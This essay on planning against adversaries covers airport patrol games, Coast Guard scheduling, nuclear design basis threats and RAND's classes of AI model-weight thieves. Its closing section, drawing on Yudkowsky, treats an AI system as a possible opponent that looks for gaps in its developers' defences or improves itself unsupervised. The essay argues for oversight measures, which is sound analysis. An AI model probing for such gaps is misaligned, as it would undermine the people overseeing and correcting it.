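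In practice, this probability is the share of simulated attackers who choose $a$. The defender then picks the defence with the best expected result, as she would against a storm. If the attacker can see her defences, she repeats the calculation for each one, so the probabilities depend on the defence.

In one of their examples, the department decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing the department's choice. Marshals reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.8 to 0.1. The department rates the outcomes from 0 to 100 as follows.

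| | No successful hijacking | Successful hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 80 | 0 |
| No marshals | 100 | 10 |

If terrorists attempt a hijacking, the expected score is 72 with marshals and 28 without. If they don't, the score is 80 with marshals and 100 without. Marshals are therefore worth having when the chance of an attempt is above 20/64, or about 31 per cent. To estimate that chance, the department imagines two kinds of terrorist, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, who differ in what they want and how well they can predict its decision.

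Predicting the terrorists' choice means estimating what they think the department will do, which depends on what they think it expects of them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua end this chain of estimates when the defender has no more information to add. The defender then uses a deliberately vague probability and checks whether the result depends on it. The method therefore still rests on judgement, and it assumes that attackers choose whatever they expect to serve them best. But it partly addresses the department's complaint about missing data, since the defender can enter a wide range for the consequences terrorists expect instead of assuming that terrorists know the true ones.

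Adversarial risk analysis can give a different answer from Brown and Cox's in their own example. Suppose the defender is sure that the attacker can research either B or nothing at all. If she puts the chance that he can research B at one half, defending against B alone leads to 120,000 expected deaths and splitting the budget leads to 132,000, so she should concentrate on B. Splitting is better only if she puts that chance above 62.5 per cent. If she has no good grounds for estimating the chance, she has more reason to follow Brown and Cox. Across their three cases, splitting leads to at most 60,000 more expected deaths than the best choice, while defending against B alone can lead to 198,000 more.

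## Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport: planning for an attacker who watches

Brown and Cox's defender could not tell how much an attacker would learn before striking. The police at Los Angeles International Airport had to assume he could learn a great deal, because anyone can watch a checkpoint from the road. They had too few officers to stop every car and too few dogs to patrol every terminal. A checkpoint that was open one day was closed the next, so an observer could have learned the pattern within days. In August 2007 the police began a trial of ARMOR, a program that schedules checkpoints at random, and in November they started using it for dog patrols too.

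Its developers, Pita, Jain and colleagues, explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008) why giving every place the same chance of a patrol is not good enough. An attack on one part of an airport might kill people, while an attack on another might only damage property. They calculated the odds of a patrol at each place by treating airport security as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game.

### One patrol and two terminals

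A hypothetical airport has two terminals and one patrol. A successful attack would do 10 units of damage at the first terminal and 4 at the second. The patrol stops any attack on the terminal it is guarding.

1. The police commit to guarding the first terminal with probability $p$ each day, and the second terminal the rest of the time.
2. The attacker watches until he knows $p$, though he cannot know where the patrol will be on the day he strikes. Attacking the first terminal does expected damage of $10(1-p)$, and attacking the second does $4p$. If he wants to do as much damage as possible, his best response is to attack wherever the figure is larger.
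3. The police can work out this response in advance for every value of $p$. They commit to the one that makes the larger figure as small as possible.

If the police always guard the first terminal, the attacker chooses the second and they lose 4. If they split their time evenly, he attacks the first, succeeds half the time, and they lose 5 on average. If they guard the first terminal with probability $p$, the expected losses from an attack on either terminal are equal when $10(1-p) = 4p$, which gives $p$ = 10/14, or about 71 per cent. The expected loss is then 2.86 whichever terminal he attacks. This is the maximin plan. It spreads protection as Golany and colleagues recommend against a strategic attacker, but it divides the probability of a patrol rather than a budget.

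Now suppose the police believe that the attacker values both terminals equally, perhaps because attacking either would bring him the publicity he wants. He will then attack whichever terminal they guard less often. Guarding the first 51 per cent of the time steers him to the second, where he does less harm, and the expected loss falls to about 2. If he had to choose without knowing how often the police guarded each terminal, the stable pair of strategies would give an expected loss of 2.86, so the police benefit from letting him observe their patrols.

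But if the police are wrong and he wants to attack the first terminal, he will succeed there almost half the time, and they will lose about 5.

| Chance of guarding the first terminal | Loss if he attacks the first | Loss if he attacks the second | Loss if he wants the most damage | Loss if he values both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 71% (maximin) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
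| 51% | 4.90 | 2.04 | 4.90 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 or 5 |

Compared with the maximin plan, relying on a model of the attacker reduces the police's loss by about 0.86 if the model is correct and increases it by about 2.14 if the model is wrong.

### Several kinds of attacker

The police can also plan for more than one attacker at once. ARMOR's developers treated attackers such as smugglers, criminals and terrorists as separate types, each with its own aims and a probability $p_l$ of being the one the police face. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the police use arrangement $i$ of their checkpoints or dogs. If type $l$ then makes attack $j$, the police receive a reward $R^l_{ij}$ and the attacker receives $C^l_{ij}$. Each type chooses the attack $j_l(x)$ that gives it the highest average reward against those odds, and the police choose the odds that maximise

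$$\sum_l p_l \sum_i x_i\,R^l_{i\,j_l(x)}.$$

The same odds $x$ have to serve against every type, because the police do not know who is watching.

Pita and colleagues give the example of a 20 per cent chance of a well-financed, hard-core attacker and an 80 per cent chance of an amateur. Suppose the same odds apply in the two-terminal airport to an attacker who wants the most damage and one who values both terminals equally. If the police guard the first terminal just over half the time, they lose about 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 on average, which is better than the maximin plan's 2.86. If the chance of the more dangerous type is 40 per cent, the average loss rises to 3.2 and the maximin plan is better. The two plans do equally well when that chance is 2/7, or about 29 per cent, so police who have no good grounds for putting it lower should prefer the maximin plan.

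The probability of facing each type of attacker mattered less at the real airport. In a test with two types, the best odds of choosing each pair of checkpoints barely changed as the chance of facing one type rose from 10 to 90 per cent. The police therefore did not need a precise estimate of how common each type was, but they still had to describe what each type wanted, and the test did not vary those descriptions.

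The rewards in the model depended on the damage an attacker could do from each road, the attacker's abilities and the traffic. Traffic mattered because officers are less likely to catch someone when it is heavy. An attacker might gain publicity even if caught, so the two sides' interests were not exactly opposed. The largest game, for the dog patrols, had 784 possible arrangements and seven terminals. ARMOR solved it for four types of attacker within 80 seconds, while an earlier method could handle no more than two types in 20 minutes.

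ARMOR then draws an arrangement of checkpoints at random. With two checkpoints and three roads, it might choose roads A and B with 70 per cent probability and each of the other two pairs with 15 per cent. Officers who receive a tip-off can force or forbid a checkpoint. The program warns them if they force an arrangement it had given a very low probability, because frequent manual changes would pull the schedule away from the calculated probabilities.

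Another version has helped the US Federal Air Marshal Service choose which flights to protect since October 2009. Better scheduling makes each marshal more useful, but it does not answer Mueller and Stewart's objection that the marshals cost more than they are worth.

### Attackers who misjudge the odds

ARMOR's calculation assumes that the attacker knows the odds exactly and always chooses his best response. But at 51 per cent, the two terminals look almost the same to an attacker who values them equally. He may misread the odds, or ignore so small a difference, and attack the first terminal. If he does this more than about 29 per cent of the time, the maximin plan is again better, even if the police were right about what he wants.

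Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested how people respond to randomised guards. Engineering students tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, modelled on the airport's eight terminals, while three pirates guarded the doors at random. Each student started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents a point. Depending on the game, students saw the guards' positions from 0, 5 or 20 past rounds, or the exact odds that each door was guarded. The experiment had 218 participants, who played 2,960 games under four sets of rewards. The researchers designed three of these sets so that small departures from the attacker's best response could cause the guards heavy losses.

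Researchers compared ARMOR's method with several others, including maximin and a new "robust" plan. The robust plan assumed that the attacker might make any choice within 2.5 points of his best one, and prepared for whichever of these was worst for the guards. It also assumed that people partly ignore what they observe and fall back on believing that every door is equally well guarded. The table gives the guards' average rewards under the first set, when players saw the exact odds.

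| Plan | Predicted reward | Reward if people choose the worst door for the guards | People whose choice was at least as good for the guards as predicted | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational attacker (ARMOR) | 0.39 | −5 | 12.5% | −2.19 |
| Robust | −0.30 | −5 | 95% | −0.33 |
| Maximin | −1.63 | −1.63 | 100% | between −1.63 and −1 |

ARMOR's method did worse than maximin because only one player in eight behaved as it predicted. The robust plan did best because it predicted people's behaviour more accurately, even though its worst-case guarantee was no better. It left one door so exposed that the guards would have lost 5 points if it had been attacked, but hardly anyone chose that door.

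The result was partly luck. The researchers had expected this version to do badly when players saw the exact odds, because it was built on the assumption that players would still partly ignore the odds. As an explanation, they suggest that people may find complicated odds hard to reason about.

Under the third set of rewards, when players saw the exact odds, ARMOR's method did significantly better than every other plan. The researchers later found a setting for the robust plan that scored −1.35 against ARMOR's −1.5, but they searched for it after seeing the first results. In the fourth set, the two sides had exactly opposed interests, so ARMOR's method and maximin gave the same plan. No other plan tested did better when players knew the odds.

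### Predicting mistakes or limiting their cost

Later researchers disagreed about whether a defender should predict an attacker's mistakes or only limit the harm they can do. The usual way to predict them is a quantal response model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If $G_i$ is the attacker's expected gain from target $i$, he chooses it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda G_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda G_j}}.$$

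When $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he comes closer to perfect rationality. If one of two targets is worth 2 points more to him, he chooses it 73 per cent of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 95 per cent of the time when it is 1.5. The defender has to estimate $\lambda$, which is difficult when there is little data on real attackers.

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that does not need the estimate. It limits the defender's extra loss from an attacker's mistake to $\beta$ times the attacker's own loss from it. Suppose that a successful attack on either terminal is worth 4 to the attacker, and that $\beta$ is 1. The police then guard the first terminal 64 per cent of the time. They lose 2.55 if he attacks the second terminal, which is his better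 target, and 3.64 if he attacks the first by mistake. The mistake leaves both sides 1.09 worse off. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the police the maximin guarantee, while a very large $\beta$ gives them the plan for a perfectly rational attacker.

The researchers compared MATCH with a quantal response plan in 104 settings, with 363 people playing 8,823 games. MATCH did as well or better in over 90 per cent of the settings.

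A year later, a better model of human choice reversed this result. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) kept the quantal response formula but replaced the attacker's expected gain with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward for success and the penalty for failure. They estimated the weights from earlier games. With those weights, a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of meeting a guard deterred players as much as a reward about 2.7 points lower. The new model's predictions fitted players' choices in 51 per cent of 100 test settings, compared with 8 per cent for the older model.

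The study involved 547 people and 11,102 games. Some of the players were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, and 27 of them contributed to each result for experts. The table counts the settings, out of 22, in which the new plan did significantly better or worse than a rival.

| Players | Rival plan | New plan better | No clear difference | New plan worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
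| Online workers | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts | Perfectly rational attacker | 19 | 3 | 0 |

Even trained experts did not choose as a perfectly rational attacker would, although they came somewhat closer than online workers. The new plan's lead over MATCH was much smaller against the experts, for whom the researchers had no earlier data. Against online workers, the lead also shrank, to 5 wins and 3 losses, when the researchers improved MATCH with their own model of human choice. In a larger game with 24 targets, the new plan at first had 8 wins and 3 losses against MATCH. After the researchers re-estimated the weights from games of that size, it had 11 wins and 1 loss.

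A model of the attacker is therefore more useful when the defender has data on similar people in similar situations. Police who catch fare dodgers every day can collect such data, but an airport that has never suffered a major attack cannot. Players in the experiments also knew every reward and penalty, and had little money at stake. A terrorist who spends months preparing may make fewer mistakes than these players, or different ones.

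### Did the deployed systems work?

ARMOR's developers first tested it in simulations. On one Friday, three dog teams placed with ARMOR's odds averaged a reward of 1.37, while six teams placed with equal odds averaged −1.47. This suggests well-chosen odds can make up for a shortage of dogs. However, the simulated attackers had exactly the aims the developers had given them in ARMOR's model, so with equal numbers of dogs ARMOR could not have done worse than equal odds.

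The airport police were pleased with the program and made several arrests at checkpoints it had scheduled, mostly of people trying to bring in weapons by car. Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment. Officers might have made the same arrests under the old schedule.

The US Coast Guard gathered more evidence with PROTECT, a related system that it began using to schedule boat patrols in Boston in April 2011. According to *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012), it was the first system in use to rely on a quantal response model. After consulting Coast Guard experts, the developers assumed that $\lambda$ lay between 0.5 and 4, and chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range. They also assumed that the attacker gains exactly what the Coast Guard loses. In such a game the maximin plan has the best guaranteed result, so PROTECT gives up some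 protection against a perfect attacker to do better against one who makes mistakes.

PROTECT did have an advantage when patrols were disrupted, for example because a crew had to leave for another job. Under the maximin plan, many targets are equally attractive to an attacker, so a gap at any one of them gives him a better option. In simulations with such disruptions, PROTECT's plan did better than the maximin plan for every value of $\lambda$ the developers tried.

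Before PROTECT, the Boston patrols followed a weekly pattern, with many on one day and few on another, and crews did not always visit the most valuable sites most often. Afterwards, the quiet day disappeared and the valuable sites received more regular visits. The U.S. Coast Guard gives a similar account of the test. These changes are good evidence that the patrols became harder to predict, but the Coast Guard had also merged some patrol areas, so it is hard to compare visits to each area before and after.

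The evidence that the port became safer is weaker. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent. Crews also began reporting illicit activity, having documented none before, with no increase in boats or staff. But the crews had also been given better guidance on how to patrol when the new schedule began, and this could explain the reports. The Coast Guard and the developers evaluated their own system, and had no comparison port that kept the old schedule.

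According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, New York adopted the system in early 2012, and the Coast Guard then decided to extend it to Los Angeles and Long Beach. The decision shows that the Coast Guard was satisfied with the system, but not that the patrols had prevented an attack. Even a comparison with a port that didn't use the system might not have settled that question, because major attacks are so rare that either port would probably have gone a decade without one.

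### Training for an attacker who knows too much

Defenders can also make the opposite mistake and assume an attacker is more capable than it is. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, tested this with simulated networks of 50 computers. An attacking program tried to take over more than 80 per cent of a network with ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays. A defending program could scan for intruders, make computers harder to break into, or restore them to a clean state. Each action carried a penalty, and some alerts were false alarms.

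The researchers trained two defenders by trial and error, each over about 3,000 simulated attacks. One faced an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and those connected to them. The other faced an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. They then tested both defenders against both kinds of attacker, and against a simpler one that followed fixed rules, with 500 runs for each combination.

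The defender trained against the all-seeing attacker did worse on average. It used 41.85 per cent of its moves to restore computers, the most expensive action, compared with 33.4 per cent for the other defender. It put less effort into the cheaper action of making computers harder to attack. The researchers conclude that developers should model what real attackers are likely to know, because a defender that overestimates them will overreact to false alarms.

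The defender trained against the all-seeing attacker had not found a true maximin plan, so the study does not show that such a plan would do as badly. The researchers report that this defender learned to limit its losses rather than to win, and that longer training, with up to 10,000 simulated attacks, made its results worse. A true maximin plan does at least as well as any other against the strongest attacker, and falls short only when the real attacker is weaker or wants something else. In the two-terminal example, the shortfall is 0.86.

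Some of the poor performance may therefore have come from training against an opponent that usually won, rather than from preparing for the worst. Developers could test this by training a defender against a weak attacker first, then gradually letting the attacker see more. If the defender still did worse against ordinary attackers after learning to compete with one that sees everything, preparing for the worst would be the more likely cause.

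## Choosing which attacker to plan for: nuclear plants and AI model weights

A defender has to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for, since overestimating the attacker wastes effort and underestimating it may mean losing everything. For nuclear power plants, the American government describes the strongest attacker that each plant must be ready for, and the owner's defence must hold against any attack up to that cap. AI companies have begun to set similar caps for attackers who try to steal a model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run.

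Let $A$ be the set of attacks within the cap, and $D(d,a)$ the damage that attack $a$ does against defence $d$. The owner looks for the cheapest defence that satisfies

$$D(d,a) \le D_{\max}\quad\text{for every } a \in A,$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the most damage the regulator will accept. An unlikely attack inside the cap matters as much as a likely one, and an attack outside it does not matter at all. Without a cap, the owner would be like the players in Wald's game of naming the higher number, since someone can always imagine a stronger attack. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives this reason for not planning against a true "worst case".

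### What a nuclear plant must withstand

The commission, or NRC, calls its cap the design basis threat and has had one in its regulations since 1979. The current wording is in *Purpose and scope* on eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations. It describes attackers who are well trained, willing to die and armed with automatic weapons and explosives. They know which equipment to destroy and may have help from an employee. They can arrive by land or water, enter at several points at once and combine the assault with a vehicle bomb. Plants must also withstand a cyber attack.

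The public rule omits the number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the bomb. The NRC keeps these details in restricted documents, since an attacker who knew them could bring more people or a bigger bomb. The secrecy is sensible, but it prevents the public from judging whether the cap is high enough.

The NRC has raised the cap over time. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, the NRC added a vehicle bomb to the threat after the World Trade Center was bombed and a vehicle broke into a nuclear site, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September 2001 attacks, the NRC increased the number of attackers, the range of weapons and the size of the bomb. The 2007 rule wrote similar requirements into the regulations and made cyber attacks an explicit part of the threat.

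Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001. The NRC answered that one official report had counted four separate hijackings, which would mean about five attackers in each. The FBI, however, had counted a single act by four teams. The NRC's own cap still depends on a judgement about likelihood. The NRC says it based the number on a statistical analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks, and its staff also thought the authorities would be more likely to detect a larger group before it struck.

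### Did the cost to industry lower the cap?

NRC staff drafted the 2003 cap in January and sent it to the nuclear industry, other agencies and state governments. The staff revised it while they were still analysing intelligence, and the commissioners voted on it in April. GAO compared the versions.

| Element | Industry's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
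| Vehicle bomb | Too unlikely, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Reduced to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | One would cost $1 million to $7 million a site, plus up to $2 million a year | Removed several | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million a site, plus $5 million a year | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by vetting staff |

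The auditors found the process generally logical, but concluded that it made it look as if the NRC had fitted the threat to what the industry considered reasonable to defend against. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, went further than the auditors. She said in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that the audit detailed the industry's inappropriate influence.

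The evidence of influence is strongest for the two weapons that the commissioners removed. Staff had reported that one had turned up in weapons caches in the United States and that the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for removing them in the document recording the decision. The Department of Energy, which sets a design basis threat for the government's own nuclear sites, had used similar intelligence and included several weapons that the NRC left out. This does not prove that the commissioners removed the weapons because of cost, since one commissioner thought the weapons were typical of an enemy state and another wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them.

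In 2007 the NRC said that the cap is the largest threat that a private security force can "reasonably be expected" to defend against, and that cost does not define it. A 1987 court ruling forbids the NRC to consider economic factors when it decides how much protection is adequate, and the NRC said it had not considered them. That is hard to reconcile with the commissioners' own accounts of 2003. One told the auditors that he had supported including a weapon because he thought the defence was affordable.

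The industry's figures allow a rough check on whether cost was a good objection. At the top of the range, defending all 65 sites against the weapon in the table would have cost $455 million at the start and $130 million a year, or about $153 million a year with the initial cost spread over 20 years. Suppose that a successful attack would cost $100 billion and that the defence would halve the risk. The defence would then be worth its cost if attackers with this weapon would otherwise succeed more than about once every 330 years. People could reasonably disagree about whether the true rate was higher or lower than that, but the commissioners had no stated criteria, so nobody had to argue the point.

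GAO recommended that the NRC adopt criteria for what is reasonable, and that a separate office deal with the industry so that threat analysts could work undisturbed. The NRC moved the first review of outside comments to another branch. GAO later marked the recommendation on criteria as implemented too, citing the 2007 rule. This seems generous, because the rule clarifies what counts as an enemy state but rejects detailed criteria for what is reasonable as "unduly restrictive".

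The argument about cost has since returned. In June 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed revising the security regulations to make them more efficient. The NRC chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replied that the only aim was to save reactor owners money.

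### Mock attacks

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force inspections, in which a professional team plays the terrorists. The team tries to reach a set of equipment whose destruction would release radioactive material. At the time of the audit, an inspection usually included three mock attacks over three days, and guards and attackers fired lasers instead of bullets.

These tests can reveal serious weaknesses. At one site the auditors visited, attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether guards had already hit the attackers by then. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months and then passed a second inspection. At another plant, attackers destroyed three of their four targets because nothing slowed them enough for the guards to reach them. Checking equipment against a list might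 not have revealed these problems.

The tests were also easier for the guards than a real attack would be. Plants had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of the date, and the mock attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period began. Before one exercise, an employee's gestures may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for. An exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so a plant with strong outer defences might never have its inner ones tested.

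The attackers also had to stay within the cap, so an ordinary inspection could not show that the cap was too low. If the commissioners removed a weapon from the list, the mock attackers could not use it, and no exercise would show what it could do. The NRC had approved tougher exercises, but only for plants that had already beaten the first two attacks and volunteered for more.

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to stop leading the mock attacks by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plants will then run the exercises themselves, and the NRC will observe one at each inspection, although its staff had recommended two. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the overhaul draws on 25 years of experience and uses about half the previous resources. An owner who has to pay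 for any weakness an exercise reveals has little reason to make the attack difficult, though an experienced observer may still notice if the exercise is badly run.

### Attacks above the cap

The NRC regulation *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* also excuses plants from protecting themselves against such enemies. It dates from 1967, when officials feared that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. The NRC did not use it to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda. The design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not who they are, so an attack can exceed the cap without coming from an enemy state.

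The most controversial omission is an attack from the air. Al-Qaeda's original plan for September 2001 included nuclear plants among its possible targets, and about 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule asked for steel barriers or similar protection against aircraft. The NRC refused, saying that actively defending against aircraft required weapons that only the military should have, and pointed to stronger airline security. It excluded air attacks because guards could not stop them, rather than because it thought them unlikely.

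The NRC says that plants share responsibility for protection above the cap with the armed forces, the police and other agencies. But it cannot order troops to a plant, and it considers a fixed boundary between the owner's duties and the government's "neither possible nor desirable". It expects guards to resist an attack above the cap as well as they can. People who live nearby bear the remaining risk and don't know exactly where the cap lies.

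Owners must still limit the damage from some attacks they cannot prevent. In 2002 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare to keep its reactor and spent fuel cool after losing large areas to fire or explosions. These preparations help whether the fire comes from an aircraft, a bomb or an accident, so they are useful even if the cap is wrong. Studies of a few plants found that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to harm the public.

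### Five classes of thief

Someone who steals an AI model's weights takes a copy, so the developer still has the original and may not notice the theft. The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, divides possible thieves into five classes by the resources they could devote to one operation.

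| Class | Attackers | Approximate upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

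Each class has a matching security level. A developer at level 3 can probably stop attackers in the first three classes, and one at level 4 can probably stop most standard state operations as well. For level 5, RAND said only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop most of the strongest attacks. It judged that nobody could reach level 5 in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

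Each class works like a possible design basis threat. A developer chooses the highest class it will plan for, then looks for defences that hold against attackers in that class and all lower ones. The scheme does not include a method for choosing that class.

### What developers have promised

Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks from their models. These frameworks generally require stronger security once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability the developer defined in advance. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's scheme directly and recommended security levels from 2 to 4, depending on the model's capabilities.

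Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets at once without singling out the company. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources. Shortly before the release, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that handle the weights. The standard therefore roughly matches RAND's third class, minus some of its insiders. One defence limits how fast data can leave those systems, which can slow a thief because the weights are very large files.

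The NRC left out aircraft because private guards could not stop them. Anthropic excluded the strongest states because it expected a model at this level to add little to the harm they could already do. Anthropic's reason has weakened. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. The states best at stealing a model may not be the ones that need its help, but they could pass it on to those that do.

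Zhang's main complaint is that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or describe them inconsistently. He focuses on people who misuse a model rather than people who steal one, but a developer's assumptions about the two groups should be consistent. A developer that tests whether a model would help a state build a weapon should also ask whether that state could steal the model.

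Most of the work needed to protect AI systems from the most capable states is unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The top ten priorities include tamper-resistant hardware to hold the weights and ways to protect them while a model is running. The highest priority is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The researchers say that AI developers face threats from states that no single company can counter.

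### Who sets the AI cap, and who tests it?

A public body sets the cap for nuclear plants, but the auditors still suspected that the companies paying for the defence had influenced it. AI companies set their own caps. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lead them all to lower their standards together.

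Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover all of risk management, not just the protection of weights. They also measure what companies have promised in writing, so a developer's score may not match its actual security.

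A mock attack on a developer would be better evidence. AI companies do hire outside specialists to try to break into their systems, but they have no equivalent of the NRC's programme, in which the attacker is agreed and a regulator watches. Gekker and colleagues say that standards for top-tier tests of this kind, and methods for auditing AI companies, still need to be developed. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. The tests are needed regardless of who sells them, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

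A regulator copying the nuclear system should also copy the separation that GAO asked for, in which analysts first list who might try to steal a model and officials then decide which of those attackers the company must stop. Someone else has to deal with the risk from attackers who are only on the first list. If a company writes only the second list, outsiders can't see which attackers it left out.

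### How high should the cap be?

Better security slows research, including safety research. Fewer people can work with the weights, those who do need more approvals, and some convenient tools are no longer allowed. A careful developer might also fall behind a careless one, although that argument is weaker if poor security would let the careless developer steal the careful one's model.

Whether a higher cap is worthwhile depends on which attackers it adds. Suppose a developer at level 3 is considering the next two levels, and each level would stop every theft by the class of attackers it adds. The costs below are hypothetical and include the value lost to slower research.

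| Step | Extra cost a year | Yearly chance of the thefts it stops | Loss from one theft at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 to 4 | 1 billion | 4% | 25 billion |
| Level 4 to 5 | 4 billion | 1% | 400 billion |

If one theft would cost 100 billion, the developer should stop at level 4, because planning for the strongest possible thief would cost 4 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of 1 billion.

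Thieves, like terrorists, can switch targets. If half of the thieves the developer stops would steal an equally capable model from a rival, the losses must be twice as large to justify each step. This makes a high cap less attractive to any one company and strengthens the case for one that all companies share.

The loss from a theft may shrink with time. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. So a thief may gain only a temporary lead over people who wait for a similar open-weight model. But a year could be long enough to do great harm, and developers may decide never to publish models with the most dangerous abilities.

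During that time, nobody can undo the theft. A developer that improves its security afterwards protects only its next model, whereas Dutch engineers who underestimate the sea can raise a dike later, and a nuclear plant's staff can keep cooling a reactor after an attack. Waiting for evidence that states are stealing weights is therefore a poor way to choose the cap, especially since a successful thief may leave none. The hardware for level 5 will also take time to develop, so a company that waits until it has trained a model dangerous enough to need it will have to either delay its work or leave the weights exposed.

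A company will also tend to count only its own losses. Suppose a theft would cost the developer in the table 30 billion in lost business and everyone else 400 billion. The developer would pay for level 4 but not level 5, even though level 5 would prevent total losses averaging 4.3 billion a year for a cost of 4 billion. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially.

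## Planning as if an AI system were an opponent

RAND's five classes cover people trying to steal a copy of an AI model. Some AI researchers argue that developers should also plan against the model itself, as if it were looking for gaps in their defences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case in two fictional dialogues in November 2017.

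The first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), takes the term "security mindset" from Schneier, who uses it for the habit of noticing how things could be made to fail. Schneier once opened a toy ant farm and found a card for ordering live ants. He was interested that the company would mail a tube of ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

### Defending against one's own assumptions

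Yudkowsky calls imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia", and thinks it is only the easier half of the security mindset. For example, a programmer who fears that someone will read the file of users' passwords might encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker may be able to make it do that. Hiding seven keys instead of one adds little, because someone who can find the first can probably find the others.

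The harder part is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. For example, a programmer can avoid relying on the assumption that nobody will read the password file by storing only a one-way hash of each password. The computer can compare this scrambled version with what a user types but cannot turn it back into the password.

Yudkowsky suggests writing down the factual assumptions behind a belief that a system is safe. For a password system, these could be that every password has at least 50 bits of randomness and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. "Nobody can guess the password" is not enough, because it only states the hoped-for result. Fifty bits allow about 1,100 trillion equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses would succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The limit on guesses rests on further assumptions, such as one guess a second on each connection,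 fewer than 300,000 connections and less than a month of trying. Together these limit an attacker to about 780 billion guesses, and an engineer can check each figure.

He applied the same reasoning to an AI system that might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching. When told that such rapid improvement was unlikely, he replied that programmers should not have to guess the speed, and should build the system to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval. More generally, he thinks developers should not let an AI system search for something that would harm them if found, and then rely on it finding nothing.

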